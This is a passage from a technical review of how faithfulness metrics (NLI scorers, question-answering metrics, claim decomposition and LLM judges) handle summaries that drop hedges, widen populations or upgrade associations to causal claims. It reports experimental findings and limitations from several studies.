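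Of the proposed causes, weak monotonicity reasoning has the most specific evidence, but that evidence is old and applies mainly to claims that widen the population. The tests used models from 2019 to 2021, and newer models such as the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck may do better. The tests also don't cover the change from "may reduce" to "reduces". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* uses 14,320 prompts to test inferences with words such as "might" and "probably", but it tests general language models.

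### Training a model to disregard hedges

One method adds hedges to the training data and trains the model to treat them as making no difference. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* because they wanted a metric that would work on dialogue. A chatbot might say "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes" in response to a source that supports only the comparison. Human annotators called this reply faithful because they ignored the personal remark, but an NLI model would reject it.

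Steen and colleagues therefore wrote a list of ten phrases for the model to ignore. Five were hedges, such as "I think", "I believe" and "I am not sure, but". The others were openings such as "Here is what I know:" and expressions of feeling such as "I love that!" They put a random phrase in front of each hypothesis in Adversarial NLI, kept the original label, and trained the model on both the new and the original pairs. This added 162,865 examples, about half of which would have begun with a hedge.

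The model therefore learned to give "I am not sure, but the drug reduces falls" the same label as "The drug reduces falls". If the source says only that the drug may reduce falls, the first sentence is much closer to the source, but this training doesn't teach the model to rate it as more faithful.

This doesn't show that the model learned to accept dropped hedges, because Steen and colleagues added hedges only to hypotheses. When a summary drops a hedge, the hedge is in the premise and missing from the hypothesis. Their phrases are also conversational, and none resembles "may" or "the results suggest". A model that learns to ignore hedges in the hypothesis might also ignore them in the premise, but Steen and colleagues didn't test this.

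Adding the phrases improved scores on the standard benchmark, even for summaries. Steen and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability (here as a percentage) that a metric scores a random faithful text above a random unfaithful one. Average AUC rose by 1.6 points across the nine datasets they used from *TRUE*, and AUC rose by 3.5 points on one of the news summary datasets. They had no definite explanation for the gains on summaries, but one possibility they raised is that the model became better at ignoring irrelevant material.

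Another of their improvements may matter more for strengthened claims. Instead of using the entailment probability alone, they subtracted the probability of contradiction:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{entailment}) - P(\text{contradiction})$$

In an invented example, an NLI model correctly labels a strengthened claim as neutral, with probabilities of 0.05 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. The new score, entailment minus contradiction, is 0. A claim that gets someone's age wrong, with 0.02 for entailment and 0.95 for contradiction, scores −0.93. The old score, the entailment probability alone, would have put both claims near the bottom, at 0.05 and 0.02, but the new one puts the strengthened claim well above the one with the wrong age.

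A strengthened claim can also get the same low entailment score as many faithful texts. Steen and colleagues found about 2,700 faithful texts with entailment scores near zero, almost all of which the model had labelled neutral. Subtracting the contradiction score from the entailment score helped because it separated these texts from real contradictions. But a threshold low enough to accept them would also accept a strengthened claim that the model had correctly labelled neutral. MiniCheck avoids this by treating neutral and contradiction as the same verdict, "unsupported".

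### Real corrections and empty phrases

A faithfulness metric's score should rise when someone corrects an error and stay the same when someone only rewords a sentence. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested this on six metrics: SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (another trained scorer), the question-answering metric QuestEval, and an LLM judge that used GPT-4o-mini. They checked whether scores depend on meaning or on surface features, but didn't examine strengthened claims separately.

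They first sorted summaries by difficulty, using a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features alone, such as how many word pairs and names a summary shares with its source, how many of its words are new and how much shorter it is. A summary counted as easy if the classifier was confidently right, medium if it was right with less confidence or wrong but very unsure, and hard if it was wrong otherwise.

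All six metrics did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did much worse on the others, while the newer metrics still did well on medium cases but poorly on hard ones. A strengthened claim that reuses nearly all of the source's words would probably be hard, because it has all the surface features of a faithful one.

Some of the drop may come from wrong human labels. A mislabeled summary is likely to look hard, since the classifier's correct answer would count as a mistake. Honovich and colleagues found wrong labels in 35 of 80 examples that their three best metrics all got wrong, compared with 10 of 100 examples chosen at random.

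The next experiment avoids part of this problem by comparing versions of the same summary. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that contained errors, along with versions that people had corrected with as few edits as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in ways meant to preserve the facts, such as using synonyms, simplifying sentences or reordering them. They checked only some of these rewrites, so the rewriting may have introduced occasional errors.

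SummaC-Conv's score didn't rise after corrections, and QuestEval's didn't rise meaningfully. AlignScore and MiniCheck did respond to corrections, but they also responded to changes that fixed nothing. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised most of the metrics at least as much as a correction did. If a metric averages sentence scores, adding a sentence that scores 1.00 to Summary A would raise its average from 0.80 to 0.83 without correcting "reduces falls".

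MiniCheck's score also often fell when an edit added a harmless negation, such as when "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" became a statement that the author did not realise the test was on another day. Only the LLM judge consistently distinguished corrections from harmless edits.

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to inflate the scores with text that adds no information about the subject. They looked for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries and settled on the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence to assert that the summary agrees with the document. Adding these to the end of a summary raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction and often more than switching to a better summarising model.

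In one example, chosen because it was striking, MiniCheck gave the claim that water has "structural memory" a score of 0.005. Adding "The document discusses" after the claim raised the score to 0.49, just below the usual threshold. Such phrases barely affected the LLM judge.

That judge had a different weakness, which was that facts from its training could affect its scores. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles, some of them altered to support a false claim. It scored an unsupported claim above a supported one in 0.2% of cases with genuine articles and 3.1% with altered articles, where the unsupported claim was the true one. The rate is still low, but this kind of error matters when a later trial has confirmed what an earlier study only suggested. A judge trained on reports of the later trial may accept "reduces falls" as a summary of the earlier study.

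Most of these experiments cover all kinds of errors, so they can't show how often a metric misses a dropped "may". But if adding an irrelevant sentence changes a score as much as correcting an error does, a small fall in the score is weak evidence of a strengthened claim.

### Trial summaries and loose paraphrases

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) is the closest test on research summaries. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-small, scored each sentence against the trial record. An annotator also rated some summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness, including whether they avoided claims that went beyond the trial's data.

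That aspect had the worst average rating, 1.55, and the NLI scores didn't track it. The correlation was −0.058, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores weakly tracked the six ratings taken together, with a correlation of 0.304. Williams later improved the NLI scores slightly by giving the models related research abstracts, but because the correlation is near zero, this improvement is little evidence that unsupported claims became rarer.

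The study has serious limits. A single person rated only 51 summaries, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.22. "Unsupported claims" also includes outright inventions, such as a biological mechanism the record never mentions, so the rating doesn't isolate strengthening. The small NLI model received the whole trial record as its premise, a set-up that Laban and colleagues had found to work badly. Its average entailment scores were only 0.16 to 0.25 for the three language models, so it was rejecting most sentences, supported or not.

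Williams explains this by saying that NLI checks whether a sentence is consistent with the source, not whether the source supports it. But entailment requires support, so a claim that is merely consistent with the source should be neutral and get a low score. The explanation may still describe how this model behaved.

Better NLI models can also be too strict. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) compared a larger DeBERTa model with human readers and found that the model used the "neutral" label more often. A metric that labels most text neutral will catch many strengthened claims, but only because it rejects so much text, including a lot that is faithful.

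Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found both kinds of error in one study. They work for the company Hosho and built a checker that uses a large DeBERTa model to link each claim in a text to evidence in the source. They tested this "entailment graph" on 390 answers that AI assistants had written from supplied material. It found 92.7% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised fewer false alarms (5.6 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5). These figures depend partly on a second language model, which decided whether each reported error matched one that people had marked.

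The graph flagged 96% of the summaries with errors but also 92% of the correct ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the NLI model, which classifies paraphrased claims as unsupported.

Yet on the AI assistants' answers, the same model used alone had scored claims containing an error far too high. Their median entailment score was 0.986, compared with 0.995 for claims without one. The graph compensated by combining many judgements, but a metric such as SummaC depends much more directly on the individual scores.

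The metrics may favor claims worded like the source, which would explain both why they pass some errors and why they fail some correct claims. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two results come from different datasets. If it is right, the metrics are especially likely to miss strengthened claims, because a sentence that copies the source except for a missing "may" would score well. They could also fail a careful paraphrase that keeps the hedge.

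## What is lost when a metric turns text into questions or short claims?

Question-answering metrics and claim-splitting methods both break a text into small pieces and check each piece against the source. If a hedge or the population a claim applies to is missing from every piece, the metric never checks it. In question-answering metrics, this happens because most questions are about nouns. In claim splitting, a qualifier can drop out when a model rewrites one long sentence as several short ones.

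### From phrases to questions

Question-answering metrics write questions about phrases in a summary, have an answering model look for the answers in the source, and compare those answers with the phrases. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, add two details that matter here. The phrases are usually names and noun phrases, and the metric discards any question that the answering model gets wrong when it reads the summary itself. The score is the average similarity over the selected phrases:

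$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sim}\big(A(q_i, D),\, a_i\big)$$

where $a_i$ is one of the $n$ selected phrases, $q_i$ is its question, $A(q_i, D)$ is the answer found in the source document $D$, and sim measures how similar the two answers are.

Several metrics established the practice of checking a summary by asking questions about it. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, which answers the questions from both the source and the summary and compares the answers by the words they share. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) does much the same, with a model that turns each summary sentence into a question almost by rule. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added a second set of questions, written from the source and answered from the summary.

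In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested alternatives for each step and combined the best. Selecting noun phrases gave a benchmark score of 77.5, while selecting only names gave 66.4, partly because the average summary contained just three names. They also replaced word overlap with a model trained on 40,000 human judgements of answers.

### The falls example as questions

Suppose a summary drops the hedge from the falls sentence: "In adults over 65, daily use of the drug is associated with fewer falls." A metric of this kind might produce these questions:

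| Selected phrase | Question | Answer from the source |
|---|---|---|
| adults over 65 | In whom is daily use of the drug associated with fewer falls? | adults over 65 |
| daily use of the drug | What is associated with fewer falls in adults over 65? | daily use of the drug |
| fewer falls | What is daily use of the drug associated with in adults over 65? | fewer falls |

All three answers match, so the summary gets a perfect score. The source says "may be associated", but none of the answers contains the verb.

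The causal version can pass in the same way. The question "What reduces falls in adults over 65?" would probably get the answer "daily use of the drug". A strict answering model should return "no answer", because the source contains no claim that anything reduces falls. Whether the metric catches the strengthened claim therefore depends on how sensitive the answering model is to the verb "reduces".

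A widened population is easier to catch, because noun phrases name populations. If the summary says "In adults", the metric selects "adults" as the expected answer, while the answer from the source is "adults over 65". QAGS and FEQA measure overlap with F1, which combines the share of each answer's words that appear in the other. Here F1 is 0.5, so the average over three questions falls to 0.83 if the other two answers match exactly.

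But F1 is symmetric, so a summary that narrowed "adults" to "adults over 65" would lose just as much. F1 also ignores meaning. "Adults under 65" shares two of its three words with "adults over 65", so it scores 0.67, higher than "adults", even though it names the wrong group. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a question about where scientists found mummified birds got "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both answers were correct, but they scored 0 because they shared no words.

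If the summary leaves the population out altogether, there is no phrase to select and no question about it.

### Questions that would work

Better questions would expose all three changes:

| Change | Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | Is the association established? | No | Yes |
| Widened population | Does the finding cover 45-year-olds? | No | Yes |
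| Causal upgrade | Does the drug itself prevent falls? | Not stated | Yes |

In theory, QAGS allows for such questions, because Wang and colleagues define the ideal score as an average over every question someone could ask about the summary. No program can generate them all, so QAGS takes ten names and noun phrases, generates 100 candidate questions and keeps the 20 most probable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more varied phrases might catch more kinds of error.

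Adding verbs to the selection would help catch causal upgrades but not dropped hedges, because the phrases come from the summary, and a summary that has dropped "may" contains no word to select. All four metrics also use answering models that pick out a short piece of the source text, so they cannot answer "no" when the source does not contain that word.

QuestEval's second set of questions comes from the source, which still contains the hedge and the population. But these questions target only names and nouns, so none of them tests "may". They could detect a missing population, because "In whom may daily use of the drug be associated with fewer falls?" has no answer in a summary that doesn't mention one. If the summary says "adults", the question has an answer, and this half of QuestEval checks only whether an answer exists, not whether it is correct.

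Using questions from the source also penalises summaries for ordinary omissions. Scialom and colleagues reduced this problem by training a model to give more weight to important questions. Even so, the correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.305 for the source questions alone and 0.465 for the summary questions alone. Fabbri and colleagues left source questions out of QAFactEval because scores based on them may mix faithfulness with relevance.

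### What the tests found

No one seems to have published a test of these metrics on hedges, populations or causal verbs. The closest evidence comes from Kamoi and colleagues, who tested QuestEval and QAFactEval on news summaries in which people had marked the words that were wrong. About 26% of those words were outside names and noun phrases, so no question targeted them.

Kamoi and colleagues then checked whether the metrics could locate errors within the names and noun phrases. On every dataset, the metrics did worse than a trivial rule that marked a noun, number, adjective or pronoun as wrong if the word didn't appear in the source. That rule wouldn't help with the falls example, because the strengthened versions add no new nouns, numbers or adjectives.

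Question-based metrics located errors poorly mainly because their questions copied errors from the summary. One summary mentioned someone collecting matchbox labels "for the past 15 years", which the article never stated. The metric generated the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The correct response is "no answer", but that marks "matchbox labels" as the error instead of "15 years". People wrote 2,186 replacement questions of varying length, but these didn't locate errors any better. Results clearly improved only when the best question for each phrase was chosen using the correct labels.

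When a summary turns an association into a causal claim, a question that copies the error could help detect it. "What reduces falls in adults over 65?" copies the unsupported verb, and a "no answer" result would rightly lower the summary's score, even though it would attribute the error to the wrong phrase. QAFactEval is the best suited to catching such errors because it scores unanswerable questions as 0 and its questions average about 17 tokens, compared with about 10 for the alternatives. Its benchmark score fell from 77.5 to 72.1 without the zero score for unanswerable questions. Kamoi and colleagues argue that a question containing nearly the whole sentence is effectively a weak test of entailment, and they recommend using entailment directly.

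But the answering models of the time were unreliable. In a check of 400 QAGS questions, the model answered 32.5% incorrectly from the article, though the article may have contained the answer. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 FEQA questions and found that the model behaved correctly on 78%. A single "no answer" was therefore weak evidence of an error. Current language models should answer much better, but Fabbri and colleagues found that swapping the answering model changed QAFactEval's score by less than two points, while the choice of phrases and questions had a much larger effect.

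All these tests are several years old and used summaries from outdated models. In Ramprasad and Wallace's experiments, correcting errors also barely changed QuestEval's scores. QAFactEval has performed better. Of the older metrics Lee and colleagues tested, it correlated most strongly with human judgements, at 0.65 on one set of news summaries and 0.31 on a harder set. An LLM judge using Llama 3.3 scored 0.66 and 0.47 on the same two sets.

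The original designs are still in use. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarisation system for languages with few resources, uses QAGS and QuestEval for evaluation. Newer metrics have replaced many of the components but kept the basic comparison. *PlainQAFact* (2025), built for plain-language summaries of biomedical research, still starts by extracting names and key phrases. *LongSumEval* (2026) uses large language models, but it also scores the similarity of two answers and counts a pair only if the score exceeds a threshold.

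*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) makes a more promising change. A language model writes questions and answers each one "yes", "no" or "unknown", first from the source and then from the summary. If the answer is "unknown" from the source but "yes" from the summary, the metric counts a hallucination. The question "Does the drug reduce falls?" would catch the change from association to causation. But "Is the drug associated with fewer falls?" might get "yes" from both texts, so the result still depends on which questions the model writes. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) calls extracting suitable questions the critical point of the approach.

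### Splitting sentences into claims

Claim splitting uses short statements instead of questions. A language model rewrites each sentence of the generated text as several statements, and a second model checks each one against the evidence. The best-known example is the metric FActScore (2023). According to *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024), its prompt gives the model eight worked examples and asks it to break a sentence into "independent facts". The score is the percentage of these facts that a knowledge source such as Wikipedia supports. Later fact-checking systems use the same two stages, and a faithfulness metric can too, with the source document as the evidence.

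A careless split of the original falls sentence might produce these claims:

- The finding concerns adults over 65.
- People used the drug daily.
- The drug is associated with fewer falls.

The third claim leaves out both "may" and the population. The source doesn't support it, so a summary that copied the source word for word would lose a point. A summary that dropped "may" would produce the same three claims, so any checking model, however good, would give both summaries the same score.

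Causal claims can disappear too. "Patients fell less because they took the drug" might become "Patients fell less" and "Patients took the drug". An observational study could support both of these claims, but neither includes the "because", which is the part the study doesn't support.

Splitting a claim into parts can hide a widened population even when the parts keep every detail. Suppose a paper reports that a drug reduced falls in mice and was associated with better sleep in adults over 65. A summary says that the drug reduced falls in adults over 65. A metric that checks separately for reduced falls and for adults over 65 will find both in the source. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) calls this an aggregation error, in which evidence covers each part of a claim but not the combination.

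### How often splitting changes the claim

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* provides the most detailed measurements. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitting methods, including their own, Claimify, on answers written by Microsoft Copilot. GPT-4o did the splitting in every case, and also judged whether each claim followed from its original sentence and context:

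| Method | Claims that followed from the original |
|---|---|
| VeriScore | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 96.6% |
| DnD | 89.1% |

A claim that lost its hedge should fail this test, so the figures suggest that good methods seldom strengthen a sentence. But the test covers every kind of unsupported claim, and the most common errors in the sample that Metropolitansky and Larson inspected were outside knowledge and invalid inferences. The figures also depend on GPT-4o detecting missing hedges. Its labels differed from the human labels on 5 of 80 claims, while an NLI model's differed on 12 or 32, depending on how much context the model received.

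A claim can also pass this test even though it has lost its scope. In one example, a podcast guest defends government regulations during an episode about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is that he "supports government regulations". A fact-checker might find that he opposes regulations in healthcare and wrongly reject the claim.

To measure this, Metropolitansky and Larson took claims that had passed the entailment test and had GPT-4o rewrite each with as much context as possible. They searched for evidence separately for each original and its rewrite, then compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5–13.5% of claims, depending on the method and search engine. Some differences may come from the searches returning different pages, which can't happen when a metric checks everything against one fixed source.

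Claim extraction can leave information out. VeriScore's claims covered 56% of the checkable information in the sentences, compared with 88% for Claimify, so VeriScore's high entailment rate came partly from extracting less. Hedged sentences are especially likely to be left out because these methods try to skip speculation. The guidelines for the study's human annotators gave "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as an example of a sentence with nothing to check. If a method treated "In adults, the drug may reduce falls" the same way, it would never check the widened population.

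Wanner and colleagues found that FActScore gave different results for the same biographies when they changed only the method of splitting the text into claims. To compare methods, they created DecompScore, the average number of claims per passage that the original sentences support. Their method scored 42.3, while FActScore's method scored about 32 and the lowest-scoring method 20.0.

DecompScore gives a higher score when a sentence is split into more, smaller claims. One biography said that the mathematician John Nash earned degrees in mathematics. Wanner and colleagues counted it as an improvement when a method listed the degrees without the field, because this made the claims more atomic. That omission does little harm in a biography, but in a medical summary the omitted detail could be the population studied. They also recommended deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't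 support. If the original said "may be associated" and the checking model noticed the missing "may", this would remove "The drug is associated with fewer falls", but the hedged claim would then go unchecked.

### Keeping the qualifiers

The main argument for both approaches is that they show where a text goes wrong. An editor can see what to fix when a metric identifies an unsupported claim, but not when it only gives the whole summary a low score. Kamoi and colleagues' results undermine this argument for question-answering metrics. The argument is stronger for claim splitting, as long as the splitting doesn't change what the original sentence meant.

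Developers can also change the rules for extracting claims, and there is some evidence that this works. All four methods in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison used GPT-4o, so the gap between 89% and 99% came from the methods and their prompts. *MedScore* (2025) adapted claim splitting to medical answers and kept more context in each claim. Its claims averaged 12.84 tokens, compared with 10.31 for FActScore. It produced the most valid claims of the four methods in its comparison and had a low error rate, although people checked the errors in only three chatbot responses. Longer claims have room for a hedge or a population, but the average length doesn't show whether they include one.

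Changing only the instructions in a prompt may not be enough to make a model keep hedges when it splits text into claims. Wanner and colleagues found that two prompts with different instructions but the same worked examples gave nearly identical splits, so a developer who wants to keep hedges should include examples that keep them. Those experiments used an older model, and newer ones may follow instructions more closely.

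Another remedy is to check the whole claim after checking its parts. Dey and Collomosse had small language models divide claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. On one fact-checking dataset, this lowered a model's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%, and adding a final check of the full claim raised it to 78.7%. In the ten comparisons where division reduced accuracy, the final check recovered 53.2% of the loss on average. Splitting claims more flexibly into short claims reduced accuracy much less, and on the same dataset it raised that model's accuracy to 93.3%.

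The results for scientific claims were mixed. After the final check, two of the three models were more accurate than they had been without any division, but the third was still about 11 points less accurate. Dey and Collomosse note that the six categories suit events better than abstract scientific relations or statistical evidence. None of the six covers how certain a claim is.

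## Do language models acting as judges notice?

In the most direct test so far, language models acting as judges missed most strengthened claims. Chen and colleagues had seven models grade scientific sentences before and after a small edit. On average, the models changed their verdict for 32% of the edits that strengthened a claim and only 21% of those that removed a hedge. The result applies less broadly because the models were all small or cheap and may not have been given the evidence behind each sentence.

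### Two scores for one judge

Chen and colleagues score each judge's invariance (S) and sensitivity (R) as rates. S is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and R is the share of strengthening edits that change it:

$$S = \Pr\big[J(x) = J(x')\big], \qquad R = \Pr\big[J(x) \neq J(x^{+})\big]$$

Here $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on the original sentence $x$, $x'$ is a harmlessly edited version and $x^{+}$ is a strengthened one.

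Neither S nor R means much without the other, because a useless judge can get a perfect score of 1 on either. A judge that passes every sentence scores 1 on S and 0 on R, while one that changes its verdict whenever any word changes scores 0 on S and 1 on R. Averaging the two scores gives each of these judges 0.5.

The pass mark affects both numbers too. Suppose a judge gives "may reduce falls" a grade of 3.5 and "reduces falls" a grade of 2.5. With a pass mark of 3, only the first sentence passes. With a pass mark of 2, both pass and the edit counts as missed, even though the judge graded the stronger sentence lower. A pass mark close to where most grades fall catches more strengthened claims, but trivial rewording also moves more sentences from pass to fail.

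Chen and colleagues therefore asked the judges for grades, tried a range of pass marks, and compared the highest sensitivity each judge reached while S was at least 0.90. A judge with an arbitrary pass mark could do worse.

### Seven edits and five controls

Four of the seven strengthening edits widen a claim's scope. The other three raise what Chen and colleagues call its "strength", meaning commitment. The last column shows how often the verdict changed, averaged over the seven judges:

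| Edit | Filed under | Pairs | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" becomes "all") | Scope | 31 | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Delete the conditions of the observation | Commitment | 33 | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a standing fact | Scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 34 | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Commitment | 49 | 23.5% |
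| Remove a hedge | Commitment | 48 | 21.0% |

One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them, but people decided whether each edit had strengthened the claim, because otherwise the experiment would only have compared one model's judgments with another's. Three annotators saw both sentences in random order, along with the evidence, and said which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. Any two annotators agreed on about 85% of the 478 sentence pairs. The majority confirmed 246 of the 288 strengthening edits, and only those count towards R.

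The five controls changed the formatting, made the wording more formal, reordered the clauses, padded the sentence, or added a phrase restating something already named. Chen and colleagues excluded the last two under a rule they had set in advance, because the annotators couldn't agree on them. The annotators disagreed partly because the model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. One annotator also thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence says about it.

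They had already removed a sixth control, which added hedges, because a new hedge lowers a claim's commitment. Steen and colleagues, by contrast, had trained an entailment metric to ignore added hedges.

That left 96 pairs covering formatting, formality and clause order. The judges might have been less steady if the controls had also included added length, which earlier work found to affect judges' verdicts.

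### What the judges missed

On average, the judges changed their verdict for 5.5% of the harmless edits (S = 0.945) and 31.9% of the strengthening ones (R = 0.319). They responded to the difference but missed about two-thirds of the strengthened claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, changing its verdict for 56.1% of the strengthening edits, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 9.3%. Both had an S above 0.90, so a test that used only harmless edits would have passed both.

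The judges were also more sensitive to scope (38.3%) than to commitment (26.2%), a gap of 12.1 percentage points. All seven judges showed a gap in the same direction, though Llama 4 Scout's was only 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 33 points and committed to treating anything below 10 as a refutation. The observed gap was just above that threshold, and its margin of error, from 5.2 to 18.9 points, extends below it.

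The size of the gap depends on whether deleting a condition counts as a change of scope or of commitment. If a study found an effect only in patients who also exercised, deleting "in patients who also exercised" extends the claim to everyone else, which most people would call a change of scope. Moving these deletions from the commitment group to the scope group leaves scope at about 38% and lowers commitment to about 22%, so the gap grows to about 0.16.

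The results in the table don't fit well with Chen and colleagues' reason for expecting judges to miss commitment edits, which was that a deleted hedge leaves nothing behind to notice. Fox and colleagues gave a similar explanation for judges that miss omissions in clinical notes. The judges missed added intensifiers, which are visible in the text, almost as often as deleted hedges. They also caught deleted conditions, which leave nothing behind, more often than widened populations.

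The size of the edit doesn't explain the pattern either. Strengthening a quantifier typically changed a sentence's length by 3.2% and removing a hedge by 4.2%, yet the judges caught strengthened quantifiers twice as often as removed hedges. The two edits they missed most both involve words for certainty or degree. Grouping the edits by whether they change such a word accounts for 50% of the variation between them, compared with 40% for the planned split into scope and commitment. But Chen and colleagues thought of this grouping after seeing the results, and seven edits are too few to establish which grouping is better.

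Of the seven edits tested, hedge removal ranked last for detection and population widening third from last. These are the two edits closest to the falls example. The experiment didn't include causal upgrades, so it doesn't show whether a judge would notice "is associated with" becoming "reduces".

### Did the judges see the evidence?

Chen and colleagues showed the evidence to the annotators and to the model that checked the edits, but they don't say whether the judges saw it too. They print the prompts for writing and checking the edits, but not the judges' prompt.

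A judge given only "The method reduces noise" can't detect that the source said "may reduce". It can rely only on how sweeping the sentence sounds and on its own knowledge of the subject. Adding "all" makes a sentence sound sweeping even without the source, but removing a hedge leaves a sentence that sounds like ordinary scientific prose. Much of the pattern in the table could therefore be due to the judges not having the evidence. A judge checking a summary for faithfulness always has the source, so it might do considerably better.

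The wording of the question could also have favoured scope. Chen and colleagues describe a highly graded sentence as well "scoped". If the prompt used that word, it gave a judge some reason to ignore a missing hedge. The same doubt applies to a result they offer as independent support. The model that checked the edits marked the claim as stronger in 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of commitment edits. It was told to judge whether the second sentence's scope was broader, narrower or the same, and "the same" is a defensible answer when the edit only removes a hedge.

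R also counts a change of verdict in either direction, so a judge that fails "may reduce falls" and passes "reduces falls" is scored as a success even though it got the pair backwards. Chen and colleagues call R a lower bound because annotators may have misread some pairs and a pass mark can hide a change of grade. But backwards verdicts inflate R, so the true rate at which judges catch a dropped hedge could be below 21%.

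Random variation can inflate R too. Given the same sentence twice, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grade only 41% of the time. Its verdicts were much steadier, changing on only about 8% of harmless edits, so random variation probably explains little of its R of 56.1%.

The experiment covered four domains so that its results wouldn't depend on a single subject. Chen and colleagues don't name the domains or give separate results for them, so it isn't clear whether the findings hold for medical research.

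### Why might asking for accuracy backfire?

Peters and Chin-Yee reported that asking a model for an accurate summary made it overgeneralise more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model responds as if it had been asked to sound certain. It would then make narrower claims but drop the hedges and conditions that read as doubt. On this account, overgeneralisation seems to rise only because scope (how broadly a claim applies) and commitment (how firmly it is stated) have been treated as the same thing.

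The experiment to test these opposite effects was never run. The body of the paper lists both effects as unmeasured, and an appendix gives only predicted changes of −0.09 for scope and +0.14 for commitment. The abstract and conclusion nevertheless describe the effects as if they had been confirmed.

The explanation also fits poorly with the finding it is meant to explain. Chen and colleagues themselves describe overgeneralisation in summaries as the closest published match to their scope edits. If a request for accuracy narrows scope, it should reduce this overgeneralisation, not increase it. The explanation could still be right about hedges, but for now it is a hypothesis.

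### Judges that mark hedges down

There is good reason to worry about backwards verdicts, because some judges penalise hedged text. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, gave five models a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark as correct or incorrect. They then added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the answer without changing its content. These are the shares of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted:

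| Judge | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

People weren't affected. On a sample of 100 answers, human judges were right 87.3% of the time with plain wording and 87.0% with hedges.

The penalty could also reverse a comparison between two models. Llama 3 70B, acting as the judge, preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. After Lee, Hwang and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%.

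Here, "I'm not sure, but" doesn't affect whether an answer matches the reference, so the verdict should stay the same, whereas in a faithfulness check, the "may" in a research finding is part of the claim, so removing it should change the verdict. Still, the results rule out the explanation that models miss hedges because they can't detect hedging at all. Llama 3 8B clearly detected it but drew the wrong conclusion. A judge with the same bias might give a summary a higher mark for dropping "may".

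The size of this penalty depends heavily on the test. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) reports a similar experiment in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In a pilot with 80 items, the judge accepted 95% of correct answers with assertive wording and 60% of those with hedges, but some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous. After the researchers repaired the sentences and expanded the test to 5,120 items, the judge accepted over 99.8% of correct answers in both styles.

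A strong preference for assertive answers remained in direct comparisons. When both answers were correct and one was hedged, GPT-4o-mini chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four ties. But when the assertive answer was wrong and the hedged one was correct, it chose the assertive answer only twice in 1,280 comparisons.

If a judge treats a dropped hedge as a matter of style, the same preference would lead it to choose the strengthened summary over the careful one. But the reference answers in this experiment were short, plain facts, so the assertive answer also matched them more closely. When the source says "may", the hedged summary is the closer match, and the preference might disappear. Datta and Baitalik tested only one judge and make no claim about hedging in general.

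### Reasoning about "might" and "probably"

A judge also has to reject the inference from "probably" to "certainly". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tests this kind of reasoning without summaries. In a typical question, the model reads that Savir is probably going to be at a party and must decide whether it is true that he might be there. The benchmark covers 13 patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. Two of the invalid patterns strengthen a hedged claim, one from "might" to "probably" and the other from "probably" to "certain".

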